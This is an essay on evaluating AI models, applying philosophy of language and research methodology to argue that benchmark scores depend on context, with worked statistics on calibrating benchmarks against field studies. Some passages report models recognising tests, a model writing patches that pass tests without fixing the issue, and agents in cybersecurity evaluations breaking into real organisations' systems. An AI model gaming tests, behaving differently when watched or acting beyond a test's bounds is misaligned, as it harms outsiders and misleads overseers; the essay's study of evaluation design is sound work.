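David Kaplan kept exact rules without removing words like "I". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Context-Sensitivity* explains that, in his theory, a word's meaning is a rule that takes the context as input and gives what the word refers to as output. Kaplan calls this rule the word's *character*. The context is represented by a short list, or *index*, which includes the speaker, time, place and possible world of the conversation.

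The character of "I" is a rule that picks out the speaker on the list. If John says "I am hungry", the rule picks out John, so the sentence is true if John is hungry at that time. If Mary says it, the rule picks out Mary. The name "John" has a constant character, which picks out John no matter who is speaking.

"I am here now" needs three rules:

- "I" refers to the speaker on the list.
- "Here" refers to the place on the list.
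- "Now" refers to the time on the list.

If John says "I am here now" in his kitchen at noon, he says that John is in his kitchen at noon. In an ordinary conversation, the place on the list is wherever the speaker is at the time, so the sentence is true whenever someone says it. But what John says isn't a necessary truth, because he could have spent noon in the garden.

Recorded messages complicate this. A person who records "I'm not here now" for callers is at home when speaking, but wants "now" to mean the time of the call. The rule doesn't determine which time goes on the list, so a theorist has to decide.

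A listener can also learn very little from a true sentence. If a friend messages you "I am here now" and you don't know where he is, you can be sure the message is true but still not know where to meet him. Similarly, someone who reads that a model scored 80% "in our standard set-up" learns little if she doesn't know what the set-up was.

Kaplan's theory suggests reporting performance as a function instead of a single number. Y(m, u, c, g) is such a function, since it gives a model's success rate only once the user, context and grader are specified. In an earlier example, a model succeeded on 90% of requests from experts and 40% of those from lay people, so "This model handles most requests" is true in an office of experts but false on a public helpline. If evaluators publish both figures, readers can use the one that fits their users, or average the two, weighted by their own mix of users.

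But the number of figures grows quickly. Five types of user, four languages, three harnesses and ten kinds of task make 600 combinations. If an evaluator tests each combination 100 times, she needs 60,000 runs, and any combination's success rate near 50% would still be uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. She has to choose a few inputs, so she needs to know which ones make the most difference.

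Words other than pronouns may need an input too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers think that "possibly" and "necessarily" depend on context, because people have different kinds of possibility in mind. "Can" may depend on context in the same way. David Lewis (1976) wrote that he could speak Finnish in the sense that, unlike an ape, he had the larynx and nervous system for it. But he told readers not to take him to Helsinki as an interpreter, because he had never learned the language.

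People who disagree about what a model "can" do may be making Lewis's two claims. Suppose a regulator says a model can write working attack code, meaning it succeeds at least once in a thousand attempts with special tools. The company replies that it can't, meaning a customer who tries once through the product will fail. Both may be right. Defining capability as what a model can do under stated conditions avoids this confusion, as long as anyone who quotes the result also quotes the conditions.

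### Leaves painted green

Kaplan's method works well for "I" because the word's meaning is a rule that it refers to the speaker. John Searle and Charles Travis argued that what people say with a sentence also depends on the occasion in ways that no word in it indicates.

Searle (1980) points out that "cut" seems to have the same meaning in "cut the grass" and "cut the cake", but someone who stabs the lawn with a knife or drives a mower over the cake hasn't done what he was told. Adding that grass should be cut with a mower isn't enough, because in another of Searle's examples, a worker on a farm that sells strips of turf is told to "cut half an acre of grass" and should slice it like a cake. Each instruction relies on assumptions about why somebody wants the thing done, and if we write those assumptions down, the new sentences rely on others.

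In Travis's example (1997), Pia paints the reddish leaves of her Japanese maple green. A photographer is looking for green leaves for a picture. Pia tells him, "The leaves are green", and that seems true. Then a botanist asks for green leaves for a study of leaf chemistry. If Pia says the same words to him, what she says seems false. The only relevant difference is what the listener wants the leaves for, since the leaves, the speaker and the meanings of the words are the same in both cases.

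The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives simpler cases. A man who is 185 cm tall is short in a conversation about basketball players but not in one about Americans in general. "Anna is ready" is neither true nor false until we know what she is supposed to be ready for. One of Carnap's own examples depends on context in the same way, since Carmel might be large for a village and small for a city.

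We could add another item to Kaplan's list, so that the leaves are green *for photography*. But the photographer may want them to stay green in the rain or to look green under a flash, and "for photography" could mean either. Travis thinks no list of such items would be complete.

In *Insensitive Semantics* (2005), Herman Cappelen and Ernie Lepore argue that most sentences have a fixed meaning. In their view, "The leaves are green" always means that the leaves are green. Pia conveys something different to each listener because of her act of speaking, not because of the sentence. They accept that a few words, such as "I", "here" and "that", depend on context, and call these the *Basic Set*.

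One of their arguments is about how we report what other people say. If John says "I am hungry", Mary can't report it by saying "John said that I am hungry", because "I" would now refer to her. But anyone can report that Pia said the leaves are green, whichever listener she was talking to. This suggests that "green", unlike "I", keeps its meaning when the speaker changes.

The argument isn't conclusive, because a botanist who heard that report and drove over to collect the leaves would have reason to complain. The fixed meaning also seems too minimal to be of much use. Anna's climbing partner can know that "Anna is ready" is true if and only if Anna is ready, and still not know whether she has packed a rope.

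Even so, the philosopher Paul Grice's distinction between what a speaker says and what he *implicates*, or conveys indirectly, is useful for interpreting scores. Someone at a party who says "That guest is thirsty" may be suggesting that the host offer him a drink. Similarly, a salesman who says "Our model scored 80% on SWE-bench" is making a claim about a test, but he has probably also led the buyer to expect that the model will work well in her own office. He can later deny having claimed this because he never said it.

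Cappelen and Lepore's position therefore partly supports the benchmark designer. "Resolved in SWE-bench" means the same thing in a research paper, an advertisement and a regulator's file, so people in different places can compare results. Travis's objection applies to the conclusions readers draw about their own work.

### Features that nobody listed

Deployments have many features that an evaluator wouldn't think to list. Few people would have listed the agent's copy of Node, for example, before a mismatch crashed the grader in SWE-Bench Pro V2.

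If Travis is right, an evaluator can't establish how a model will behave in deployment by checking off a list of every relevant feature. But a test can include features she doesn't know about. Suppose the buyer picks 300 of last month's requests at random, has the agent attempt them in her own set-up, and asks her staff to judge the results. The odd features of her office will appear in the sample about as often as they do in her work. She doesn't need to know in advance which ones matter, just as Pia's botanist can find out whether painted leaves suit his study by trying some.

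A sample can still miss a rare feature. It also covers only what her programmers asked for last month, and they may start asking for other things once they see what the agent does well. Travis's objection is more serious for a regulator, who may have to judge uses that don't exist yet and so can't be sampled.

### When the listener can ask

People usually understand each other without a complete list of relevant features, partly because they can ask questions. The botanist can find out that Pia's leaves are no good to him by asking, "Are they naturally green?" In a test made up of single written questions, there is no conversation in which to ask for clarification.

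*On General Language Understanding* (Schlangen, 2023) made this complaint about the broad language benchmarks of the time, such as SuperGLUE, a set of reading and reasoning tasks. The best model had scored 91.3 on SuperGLUE, compared with an estimated 89.8 for people. Schlangen reports that most researchers had concluded that the tasks missed much of what understanding language involves, rather than that machines had come to understand language in general.

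He sorts uses of language by how much the people involved can interact and how much history or setting they share. These examples illustrate the four combinations:

| | Much shared context | Little shared context |
|---|---|---|
| Much interaction | A parent talking with a small child | A caller talking to a helpline |
| Little interaction | A note left for a flatmate | An encyclopedia article |

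Schlangen argues that the large general benchmarks all belonged in the same category as the encyclopedia article, whose writer has to supply everything in advance because the reader can't interrupt and may know nothing about the situation. Children learn face-to-face conversation first and formal writing much later, whereas language technology began with formal writing. He admits that this difference may not mean anything but worries that researchers will neglect whatever the benchmarks leave out.

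In a conversation, unlike with a written passage, each person also has to keep track of what the other already knows, ask when something is unclear and remember what they have agreed. Schlangen calls for tests that cover conversation as well as written text, and for designers to say what they think understanding consists of.

His other concern is that answers serve a different purpose in use than in a test. A correct test answer is a sign of what the model can do, but people using the model treat its answer more like a commitment, so they want to hear the reasons for it and know who will take responsibility if it is wrong. He doubts that a machine can make such a commitment without a person behind it. In the Sphinx example, the company has to decide which of its staff will take responsibility for the agent's patch, and it can't decide that from a test score.

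These views concerned the benchmarks of 2023. Schlangen wrote then that nobody had proposed a standard way to evaluate more interactive or context-dependent uses of language, and mentioned clembench, in which models play conversational games, as a first attempt. Interaction is now much more common in tests. τ-bench uses a simulated customer, ChatBench used real people, and Dialogue-SWEBench adds conversation to programming tasks.

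His point about shared context has held up better. The participants in ChatBench and the customers in τ-bench have no past dealings with the model, so these tests can't show how the model would use a shared history. An agent that has worked with the same programmer for six months may pick the right manual when she says "the manual", or may repeat an old mistake that nobody corrected.

### Carnap's exact replacements

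P. F. Strawson's objection would remain even if a test included conversation and a realistic setting. It concerns *explication*, for which Carnap's standard example is the replacement of "warmer", a vague concept that depends on how things feel, with the more exact "temperature". Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson’s critique of explication as a method in philosophy*, sets out the four requirements that Carnap placed on the new concept. The table applies them to temperature and to the rule that SWE-bench uses:

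| Requirement | "Temperature" for "warmer" | "Resolved in SWE-bench" for "repairs the fault" |
|---|---|---|
| *Similarity*: we can use the new concept in most cases where we used the old one | Things that feel warmer usually have a higher temperature | Uncertain: by METR's figures, maintainers would accept only about 40% of the patches that pass, though they refuse some for style |
| *Exactness*: explicit rules govern its use | Thermometers supply the rules | The hidden tests supply the rules |
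| *Fruitfulness*: it helps us state general laws | It appears in the gas laws | It depends on what the scores predict |
| *Simplicity*: its definition and laws are simple | One number on a scale | One percentage |

Physicists use temperature because it is fruitful. If we know only that the gas in a sealed, rigid container will get warmer, we can predict at most that its pressure will go up. With temperatures we can also predict by how much, since heating the gas from 300 to 330 kelvin raises the pressure by 10%. Nobody has found a law like that for SWE-bench, so a buyer can't work out how many more requests a model will resolve in her office if its score goes up by ten points.

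Carnap didn't think an explication could be right or wrong. Schroeder and Preston explain in *Explication, description and enlightenment* (2019) that he considered the original concept too inexact for that, and asked only whether the new concept was satisfactory, or more satisfactory than another. Similarly, we can ask whether SWE-bench's definition of a repair serves a given purpose better than another would, but it makes little sense to ask whether it is the true definition.

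A concept's purpose may have nothing to do with laws. Pinder gives the example of Eris, an icy body more massive than Pluto. When it was discovered, astronomers couldn't say whether it was a tenth planet, so they adopted an exact definition of "planet" that excluded both Eris and Pluto. The new concept was useful because it gave them an orderly way to classify objects. Pinder concludes that a concept's fruitfulness should depend on what the people who introduce it are trying to do.

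### Strawson's objection and Carnap's microtome

Strawson's essay and Carnap's answer both appear in *The Philosophy of Rudolf Carnap* (1963), a volume of the Library of Living Philosophers. Strawson accepted that scientists may replace a vague concept for scientific purposes, but he objected when a philosopher offered the replacement to someone puzzled by the original. He compared this to handing a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the human heart.

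Pinder gives an example based on Strawson's remarks about warmth. A plate feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. It can't be both, and we have no reason to say that only one of them is wrong, so it seems that the plate isn't really warm or cold at all. Talking about temperature instead removes the puzzle, because a thermometer reading doesn't have to match what anyone feels. Strawson objects that this changes the subject and leaves unexplained what was wrong with the argument about warmth and why it seemed convincing.

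Carnap answered by comparing ordinary language to a pocketknife, which is useful for a hundred purposes but too crude for others. A bacteriologist who needs very thin slices uses a microtome, an instrument made for cutting them. Nobody would accuse the bacteriologist of avoiding the problem of how to use a pocketknife correctly.

Patrick Maher, who otherwise defends explication, thinks the comparison misses Strawson's point, and Pinder agrees. The bacteriologist wanted to learn about bacteria, but Strawson was talking about someone who wants to know how to use the pocketknife, and he can't learn that from a microtome.

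Carnap also argued that people often deceive themselves when they think they know how to use an everyday concept. As evidence he cited Zeno's paradoxes, ancient arguments that seem to show that nothing can move. Schroeder and Preston reply that it took a philosopher to raise that difficulty. People who say that the bus is moving use the word "moving" correctly, even if they can't answer Zeno.

This exchange helps explain why a researcher and a buyer can both be right about the same benchmark. A researcher who wants to know whether a new training method helps a model pass a fixed set of tests is like the bacteriologist. He isn't asking what programmers mean by a good repair, so it's no objection that his tests don't measure it. The buyer wants to know about repairs that her programmers would call good. If a salesman answers her with only a SWE-bench score, he has changed the subject in the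 way Strawson described.

### Keeping the old concept beside the new one

Pinder disputes the common view that Strawson dismissed explication as irrelevant to philosophy. On Pinder's reading, Strawson's charge of changing the subject applies when someone replaces the concept that caused the puzzle with one designed for science, which Pinder calls a full explication. In a partial explication, people introduce the new concept but keep using the old one, so they can still ask the original question.

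Evaluators need the old concept to find mistakes in a benchmark. OpenAI's engineers had an idea of "correct" that didn't depend on the pylint tests, so they were able to discover that those tests could reject correct solutions. If a correct patch had meant only one that passes the tests, they couldn't have found this mistake.

According to Maher, the new concept can help answer questions about the old one. To find out whether a vague sentence is true, we can write an exact version of it and find out whether that is true. Trying to write the exact version may show that the original was ambiguous. If the two concepts have agreed in other cases, we have reason to expect them to agree in this one. We may also be able to turn the proof of the exact sentence into an argument about the original.

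Benchmark designers get the first of these benefits whenever they write a test. Someone writing a test for "please fix" has to decide what the request covers, and may realise only then that the wording is unclear. A buyer hopes for the second benefit. If passing the tests has coincided with satisfying her reviewers on past requests, she can expect the same on the next one.

Schroeder and Preston doubt that Maher's method achieves much. We want an exact concept because it is unclear how the old one applies in some cases, and those are the cases we learn least about from the two concepts' agreement elsewhere. A result about one concept doesn't carry over to the other if they are very different, and if they are almost the same, we might as well have argued about the old one directly.

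Their dilemma is less damaging for a buyer, because she can check how often the tests agree with her staff. She can run the tests on patches for some past requests and ask her staff to judge the same patches. If the results usually agree, on vague requests as well as detailed ones, the tests might save her a great deal of reviewing, even though the two concepts are different.

Philosophers have tried something similar. Jonah Schupbach tested an exact measure of how well a hypothesis h explains evidence e:

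E(e, h) = [Pr(h | e) − Pr(h | not e)] ÷ [Pr(h | e) + Pr(h | not e)]

Pr(h | e) is the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. The measure runs from −1 to 1. Suppose that urn A contains 30 black balls and 10 white ones, urn B contains 10 black and 30 white, and someone picks an urn at random and draws a black ball. The probability that the ball came from urn A is 0.75. If the ball had been white, the probability would have been 0.25. "The ball came from urn A" therefore scores (0.75 − 0.25) ÷ (0.75 + 0.25), or 0.5, as an explanation of the black ball.

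Schupbach showed people draws and asked them to rate both explanations after each one. On average, his measure came closer to their ratings than any other he compared. Pinder accepts this as a good way to check similarity but doesn't think it answers Strawson, because someone still has to explain how the exact concept relates to the ordinary one. Strawson claimed that this explanation is what really solves a philosophical problem. Pinder thinks Strawson overstated this, because people need the exact concept before they can make an argument like Maher's.

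Similarity also matters less when the aim is prediction. Many of Carnap's readers think he gave fruitfulness priority over similarity, and a buyer has good reason to do the same. If scores on a puzzle unlike her work reliably predicted which patches her reviewers would accept, she should use the puzzle rather than a test that closely resembled her work but predicted nothing.

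## Exactness against realism in the design of evaluations

A buyer is unlikely to find a puzzle whose results predict which patches her reviewers will accept, so she has to decide how closely a test should resemble her work. *Exactness* is how precisely an evaluator specifies the tasks, conditions and scoring, so that someone else can repeat the test. *Realism* is how closely the test conditions match those of deployment. She would like both, but most realistic features add variation, cost or a need for judgement.

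Suppose an evaluator starts with the Sphinx task from SWE-bench and replaces the issue text with "The parameter headings look broken, please fix." Hidden tests can no longer show whether a patch does what the programmer wanted, so a person has to judge each one. At 15 minutes a patch, 1,000 patches take 250 hours. If the evaluator also lets a programmer answer the agent's questions, three plausible replies at each of five turns allow 243 possible conversations, and two models may never face the same one. If she then moves the test into a working office, colleagues will change the files while the agent works, so nobody can repeat the test exactly.

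Human judges are also less consistent than a test suite, which usually returns the same result for the same patch. METR found that maintainers rejected some patches that their own projects had previously merged.

Evaluations can gain some realism with little loss of exactness, though. Kim and colleagues reworded SWE-bench tasks to resemble real requests and kept the hidden tests, so other researchers can still repeat the experiment.

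### McGrath's three aims

Researchers who study people have the same difficulty. The psychologist Joseph McGrath wrote in 1995 that they want results that apply to many kinds of people (generality), exact measurement with control over other influences (precision), and a setting like the one they want to learn about (realism). Mutlu, in *Methodological Choices*, a set of course slides, reproduces the page on which McGrath explains how pursuing one aim gets in the way of the others:

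- A laboratory experiment gives precision, but the researcher's controls make the situation less natural and narrow the range of people the findings apply to.
- A field study keeps the situation natural, but it covers fewer kinds of people and gives less precise information.
- A sample survey covers many kinds of people, but it takes their answers out of context, measures few behaviours and doesn't control outside influences.

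McGrath concludes that no method can maximise all three, and that every method is flawed in its own way.

King, Hebl and colleagues (2012), in *Field Experiments on Sensitive Organizational Topics*, argue that a field experiment can combine precision with realism. They describe a study by Agerström and Rooth, who applied for 985 job openings in Sweden with applications that were identical except for the photograph, which varied at random in the person's gender and weight. The employers were making real decisions, yet the researchers could trace differences in interview offers to the photograph.

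METR's first trial with programmers had the same design, randomly assigning when they could use AI on their own projects. The weak point of both studies is that their results may not generalize. King and colleagues think random assignment helps here too, but it only shows that AI caused the slowdown among those 16 developers, not that it would have the same effect on a buyer's staff.

King and colleagues also quote the economists Carpenter, Harrison and List, who warn that laboratory "control" may be the opposite of control if the set-up seems artificial to the participant. Similarly, when a model identifies a task as a possible test, the evaluator has held other conditions constant but added an influence that is absent, or much weaker, in deployment.

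### Levins's three ways to simplify

The biologist Richard Levins had made a related claim about mathematical models. A faithful model of several species evolving together might need 100 simultaneous equations, writes Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*. Some of its quantities would take a lifetime to measure, and nobody could solve the equations or make sense of the answer. Biologists therefore simplify, and Levins describes what different groups of them give up:

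| What they give up | What they keep | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | Realism and precision | A model of one fishery that gives numerical forecasts |
| Realism | Generality and precision | General predator-prey equations that ignore time lags |
| Precision | Generality and realism | A prediction that one group of species uses a wider range of habitats than another, without saying how much wider |

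"Precision" here means how fully a model specifies its assumptions and predictions, which is close to exactness in an evaluation. It isn't the same as a small margin of error.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that adding a variable to a model can improve it in all three respects. Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, agrees that this can happen. He had claimed only that nobody can *maximise* all three together. He pictures the available models as a region on a graph, with one aim on each axis. A poor model lies well inside the region and can improve on both axes, but a model on the boundary can gain on one axis only by losing on the other.

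A benchmark with a faulty grader can be made more exact without becoming less realistic. For example, adding the missing function name to the description of the pylint task would make the task both more exact and a better measure of repair, so designers can't blame the trade-off for errors like this one. An evaluator may also run out of money or time long before she reaches any theoretical limit. Rice (2025), in *The Experiment-Applicability Tradeoff in Scientific Model Building*, argues that most discussion of Levins has overlooked practical constraints of this kind.

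Levins also points out that adding detail can make a model less realistic. For example, a modeller who replaces the general term "nutrients" with zinc and magnesium, but leaves out nitrogen, misrepresents how plants grow. Simulated users carry the same risk. Adding a single polite, forthcoming customer to a benchmark that previously left out customer behaviour implies that other customers are like him.

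His remedy is to study a problem with several models that make different simplifications, and to trust a conclusion that they share. In his words, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." The simplifications do have to be independent, as one of his own examples shows. It begins with a standard equation for population growth:

dx/dt = r × x × (K − x) / K

Here x is the size of the population, r is its growth rate and K is the number that the environment can support. Biologists had concluded from this equation that a higher r leads to a smaller population on average. A model with many predators and prey gave the same result. But both models contained an unintended assumption that a high r also makes an overgrown population crash faster.

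Levins notes that adding deaths from outside predators can reverse the result. If predators kill animals at rate p, the population settles at K × (1 − p/r). With K at 1,000 and p at 0.2, raising r from 0.4 to 0.8 increases the population from 500 to 750.

Three benchmarks made of complete, carefully written questions could all rank the same model first even if another model handles vague requests better. If a benchmark, a panel of reviewers and records from real use all point to the same model, that is stronger evidence, because the three methods share fewer assumptions.

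### Mook's defence of artificial tests

In 1983 the psychologist Douglas Mook argued that critics often fault an experiment for failing to represent the real world when its designers never intended it to. Some experiments test only whether something *can* happen, however rarely. A regulator might use such a test to find out whether a model can write working attack code. The buyer wants to know how often her agent will succeed, so Mook's defence doesn't cover her use of a score.

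Mook adds that artificial conditions sometimes strengthen a conclusion about real life. If a model can't fix a bug even with a complete description and a tidy repository, it will probably fail when the request is vague. The argument works only if the missing features would have made the task harder. In ChatBench, people using the weaker Llama model often did better than the model did alone, so a poor score without users wouldn't have justified rejecting the model.

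Chow (1987), another psychologist, thinks Mook conceded too much. In *Science, Ecological Validity and Experimentation*, he argues that an artificial observation may be just what a researcher needs to test a theory. Suppose you find a wet road and want to know whether it rained or someone washed the road. Wet streets in a nearby town resemble the road, but someone could have washed those too. Wet leaves at the top of a tall tree are much better evidence of rain, even though they look nothing like a road.

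Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model can repair code or only reproduces published repairs. More tasks from popular GitHub projects would be realistic, but a model could succeed on them either way. A fault in a newly invented programming language would distinguish these possibilities better, although no customer would request that repair.

### How much bias a large benchmark can afford

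For someone who does want to know the deployed success rate, the choice is often between a large test under the wrong conditions and a small one under the right conditions. The *standard error* is the typical size of the error due to chance. For a success rate p measured on n independent cases, it is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Near p = 50%, a benchmark of 1,000 items has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points and a field study of 100 cases has one of 5 points. The benchmark also has a bias B, the average gap between its score and the deployed rate. Its typical error combines the two:

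typical error = √(B² + standard error²)

Suppose the 100 field cases are a random sample of the buyer's requests and her own staff judge the results, so the field study has no bias. The benchmark then gives the better estimate only if √(B² + 1.6²) is less than 5, so the benchmark's bias, B, must be below about 4.7 points. Making the benchmark ten times larger would raise that limit only to 5.0 points.

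| Bias of the benchmark | Typical error with 1,000 items | Field cases needed to do as well |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 points | 1,000 |
| 2 points | 2.5 points | 385 |
| 4.7 points | 5.0 points | About 100 |
| 6.4 points | 6.6 points | 58 |
| 24.2 points | 24.3 points | 5 |

The last two biases are the average drop Kim and colleagues found with realistic requests and the average gap METR found between passing tests and satisfying maintainers. A benchmark that is off by 24 points estimates the deployed rate no better than five cases do, and five cases are too few to choose a model on.

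The comparison makes the field study look more precise than it is, because real cases are rarely independent. If 100 requests come from ten programmers, requests from the same person will tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between outcomes for the same person is 0.1, the 100 requests provide about as much information as 53 independent ones. The standard error rises to 6.9 points, and the benchmark can then have a bias of about 6.7 points and still be as accurate as the field study.

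The benchmark is much better at comparing two models, because any bias they share cancels out. Suppose both models attempt the same tasks, and on 20% of them one succeeds and the other fails. If the models are close, the standard error of the difference is about √(0.2/n), which is 1.4 points for a benchmark of 1,000 items and 4.5 points for a field study of 100 cases. The benchmark can therefore detect a lead of about three points, while the field study can miss a lead of eight points.

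The benchmark now gives the better estimate if the two biases differ by less than about 4.2 points. But in ChatBench they differed by 16 points, the amount by which GPT-4o's lead over Llama shrank when people used the models.

Psychologists have checked how often comparisons made in a laboratory hold up outside it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab*, Craig Anderson and colleagues compared laboratory and field research on 38 topics in 1999 and found a lot of agreement. Mitchell (2012) repeated this with 217 comparisons and found closer agreement in research on workplaces than in social psychology. These studies compared the effects of treatments, which are more like the gap between two models than one model's success rate. They give some reason to expect comparisons between models to carry over, but because they concern people, they can't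 show that a particular benchmark's will.

### Five designs

An evaluator can restore the missing context in stages. *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap* (Liao and Xiao, 2023) distinguishes realism of context, which concerns the task and setting, from realism about human requirements, which concerns whether the measure reflects what people need. A design can improve one without improving the other. For example, a simulated customer makes the setting more realistic, but the standard of success stays the same if a program still grades the result.

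| Design | What it restores | Main costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions | Little beyond the task | Writing and checking the questions | The user, the situation and what people do with the answer |
| Simulated users | A conversation | Computing time, and checks against real people | How people misunderstand, object and act on advice |
| Expert-judged work tasks | Professional materials and standards | Many hours of expert time | Colleagues, later revisions and use of the finished work |
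| Randomised user studies | Real people, and a comparison with working without the model | Recruitment, pay and months of work | Rare failures, and people unlike the participants |
| Monitored limited release | The live product, users' own purposes and real consequences | Monitoring, privacy protection and possible harm | Users who don't yet have access, and what would have happened without the system |

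GDPval, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses expert judges. Experienced professionals from 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own jobs, and others in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. Experts can judge qualities that hidden tests can't measure, such as whether a report is fit to send to a client. But the model received a full description of each task and made a single attempt, so the results don't show how well it would have worked out what a client wanted from a vague request.

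An evaluator can choose between these designs by starting from the question she wants to answer, as Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) do in *Reality Check*. Benchmarks suit questions such as how often a system can produce the most accurate answer. To find out whether AI assistants improve the quality of work, researchers need to study people using them, in a laboratory or in the workplace. A field study also captures effects that don't appear in any single output, such as when users gradually stop checking the agent's patches.

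A buyer can combine evaluation designs to limit costs. Liao and Xiao describe a framework from research on explaining AI decisions, in which evaluators can use people doing real tasks, people doing simplified tasks, or a formula in place of people. Each option is cheaper and less realistic than the one before it. A buyer with ten candidate models could use fixed questions to drop those that can't do the basic work, then have her staff judge the remaining two or three on real requests.

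Even a limited release can miss a rare but serious failure. If a company watches 10,000 conversations and sees no serious failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. A full release with 10 million conversations might produce 3,000 serious failures. A company can reduce this risk by expanding access in steps, but each step exposes more people to any failures the earlier steps missed.

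### Correcting a cheap test with a small field study

A large cheap test and a small realistic one can be worth more together than apart. Suppose the buyer has automatic tests for 1,000 past requests. She has the agent attempt them all, and 60% of its patches pass. Her staff then judge 100 patches chosen at random, of which 60 passed the tests and 40 failed. They accept 45 of the patches that passed (75%) and four of those that failed (10%). The earlier formula for the share of patches that users would accept gives:

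U = s × a + (1 − s) × b = 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 49%

The automatic score was 11 points too high. The standard error of the corrected figure is:

√( [s × a × (1 − a) + (1 − s) × b × (1 − b)] / n + (a − b)² × s × (1 − s) / N )

With 100 judgements (n) and 1,000 automatic results (N), this comes to 4.0 points. With the 100 judgements alone it would have been 5.0 points, and she would have needed about 158 judgements to get it down to 4.0.

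How much the automatic tests add depends on how well they agree with her staff. The next table assumes that half the patches pass.

| Passing patches that staff accept | Failing patches that staff accept | Standard error | Equivalent number of judgements without the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 5.0 points | 100 |
| 75% | 25% | 4.4 points | 129 |
| 90% | 10% | 3.3 points | 236 |
| 95% | 5% | 2.6 points | 369 |

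In the first row the tests are useless, because staff are as likely to accept a patch that failed as one that passed. In METR's unadjusted figures, 58% of patches pass and maintainers accept about 40% of those. At those rates, 100 judgements combined with the tests would give only as much precision as about 124 judgements alone. Calibration removes the bias in every case, but it saves much reviewing only when the tests already predict staff decisions well.

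A correction calibrated once works for later models only while a and b stay the same, and a new model can change them. METR found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote more patches that passed the tests without properly fixing the issue than its predecessor did. Users may also start sending harder requests, a new harness may change the kind of mistakes the agent makes, and busy reviewers may lower their standards. If the tests leak into training data, a is likely to fall.

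A small repeat check will usually reveal a large change. Suppose staff used to accept 90% of passing patches. After a model update, the buyer has them judge 50 new ones and will recalibrate if they accept 40 or fewer. If nothing has changed, she has about a 2% chance of a false alarm. If the acceptance rate has fallen to 70%, she has a 96% chance of noticing, but if it has fallen only to 85%, her chance is about 21%. She therefore needs a larger sample if a five-point change would alter her decision.

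### What realism costs

Real requests contain names, passwords, medical details and trade secrets. Evaluators can remove them, as OpenAI did when it built tests from real conversations, but this may also remove details that made the task hard. Evaluators often can't publish the requests, so other researchers can't repeat the test or check it for mistakes. A company that wants an outside check may have to let auditors work inside its own systems.

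Realistic studies are also slow compared with how quickly companies replace their models. Bean and colleagues tested an OpenAI model in their medical trial, and OpenAI had retired it by the time they published. Researchers can score a new model on a benchmark within days. Findings about people may stay relevant longer than findings about a model, since patients will probably keep leaving out symptoms whichever chatbot they use. A trial that records where conversations go wrong is therefore more useful to later readers than one that reports only a success rate.

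The most serious harm arises when an agent can act outside the test. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents in cybersecurity evaluations had broken into the systems of real organisations. Unlike people who join a medical trial, these organisations had not agreed to take part.

Live networks, working passwords and real services make a test more convincing but also let an agent do damage. Cutting them off protects outsiders but leaves cues that a model can use to recognise the test. Evaluators can give the agent imitation services or disposable copies, allow connections only to approved addresses, and have someone watch the run and stop it if necessary. They should also test the barriers before putting a capable agent behind them. There is a strong case for accepting less realism when testing dangerous abilities, because an isolated test can still show that a model can break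 into a system, although it is a poorer guide to how often the model would try.

### What official guidance asks for

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models. Developers who sign up to this chapter commit to evaluations with internal validity, external validity (the results can serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test) and reproducibility. They also agree to test models with the tools and surrounding software they expect in use, and to keep gathering evidence after release.

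The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023. NIST recommends that organisations demonstrate a system's performance under conditions similar to those of deployment and document the limits on how far the results generalise. Any people involved in an evaluation should be representative of the relevant population.

Neither document gives a figure for how similar the conditions must be or how large a gap is acceptable. Schwartz and colleagues find a related omission in benchmarks, which help to set minimum scores but rarely define adequate performance for a given policy. Some vagueness is reasonable, since a single threshold would make little sense for both a coding assistant and a medical adviser. But it also lets a developer call a test realistic without measuring how far its results differ from the system's performance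 in use.

A regulator could ask developers to report how far each benchmark score differs from results on real or realistic cases, how uncertain that difference is, how many cases they checked and who judged them. For example, a developer might report that a benchmark overstated success by 11 points, give or take eight, on 100 randomly chosen requests last month. The regulator could check that claim and use its date to decide when to ask for a new measurement.
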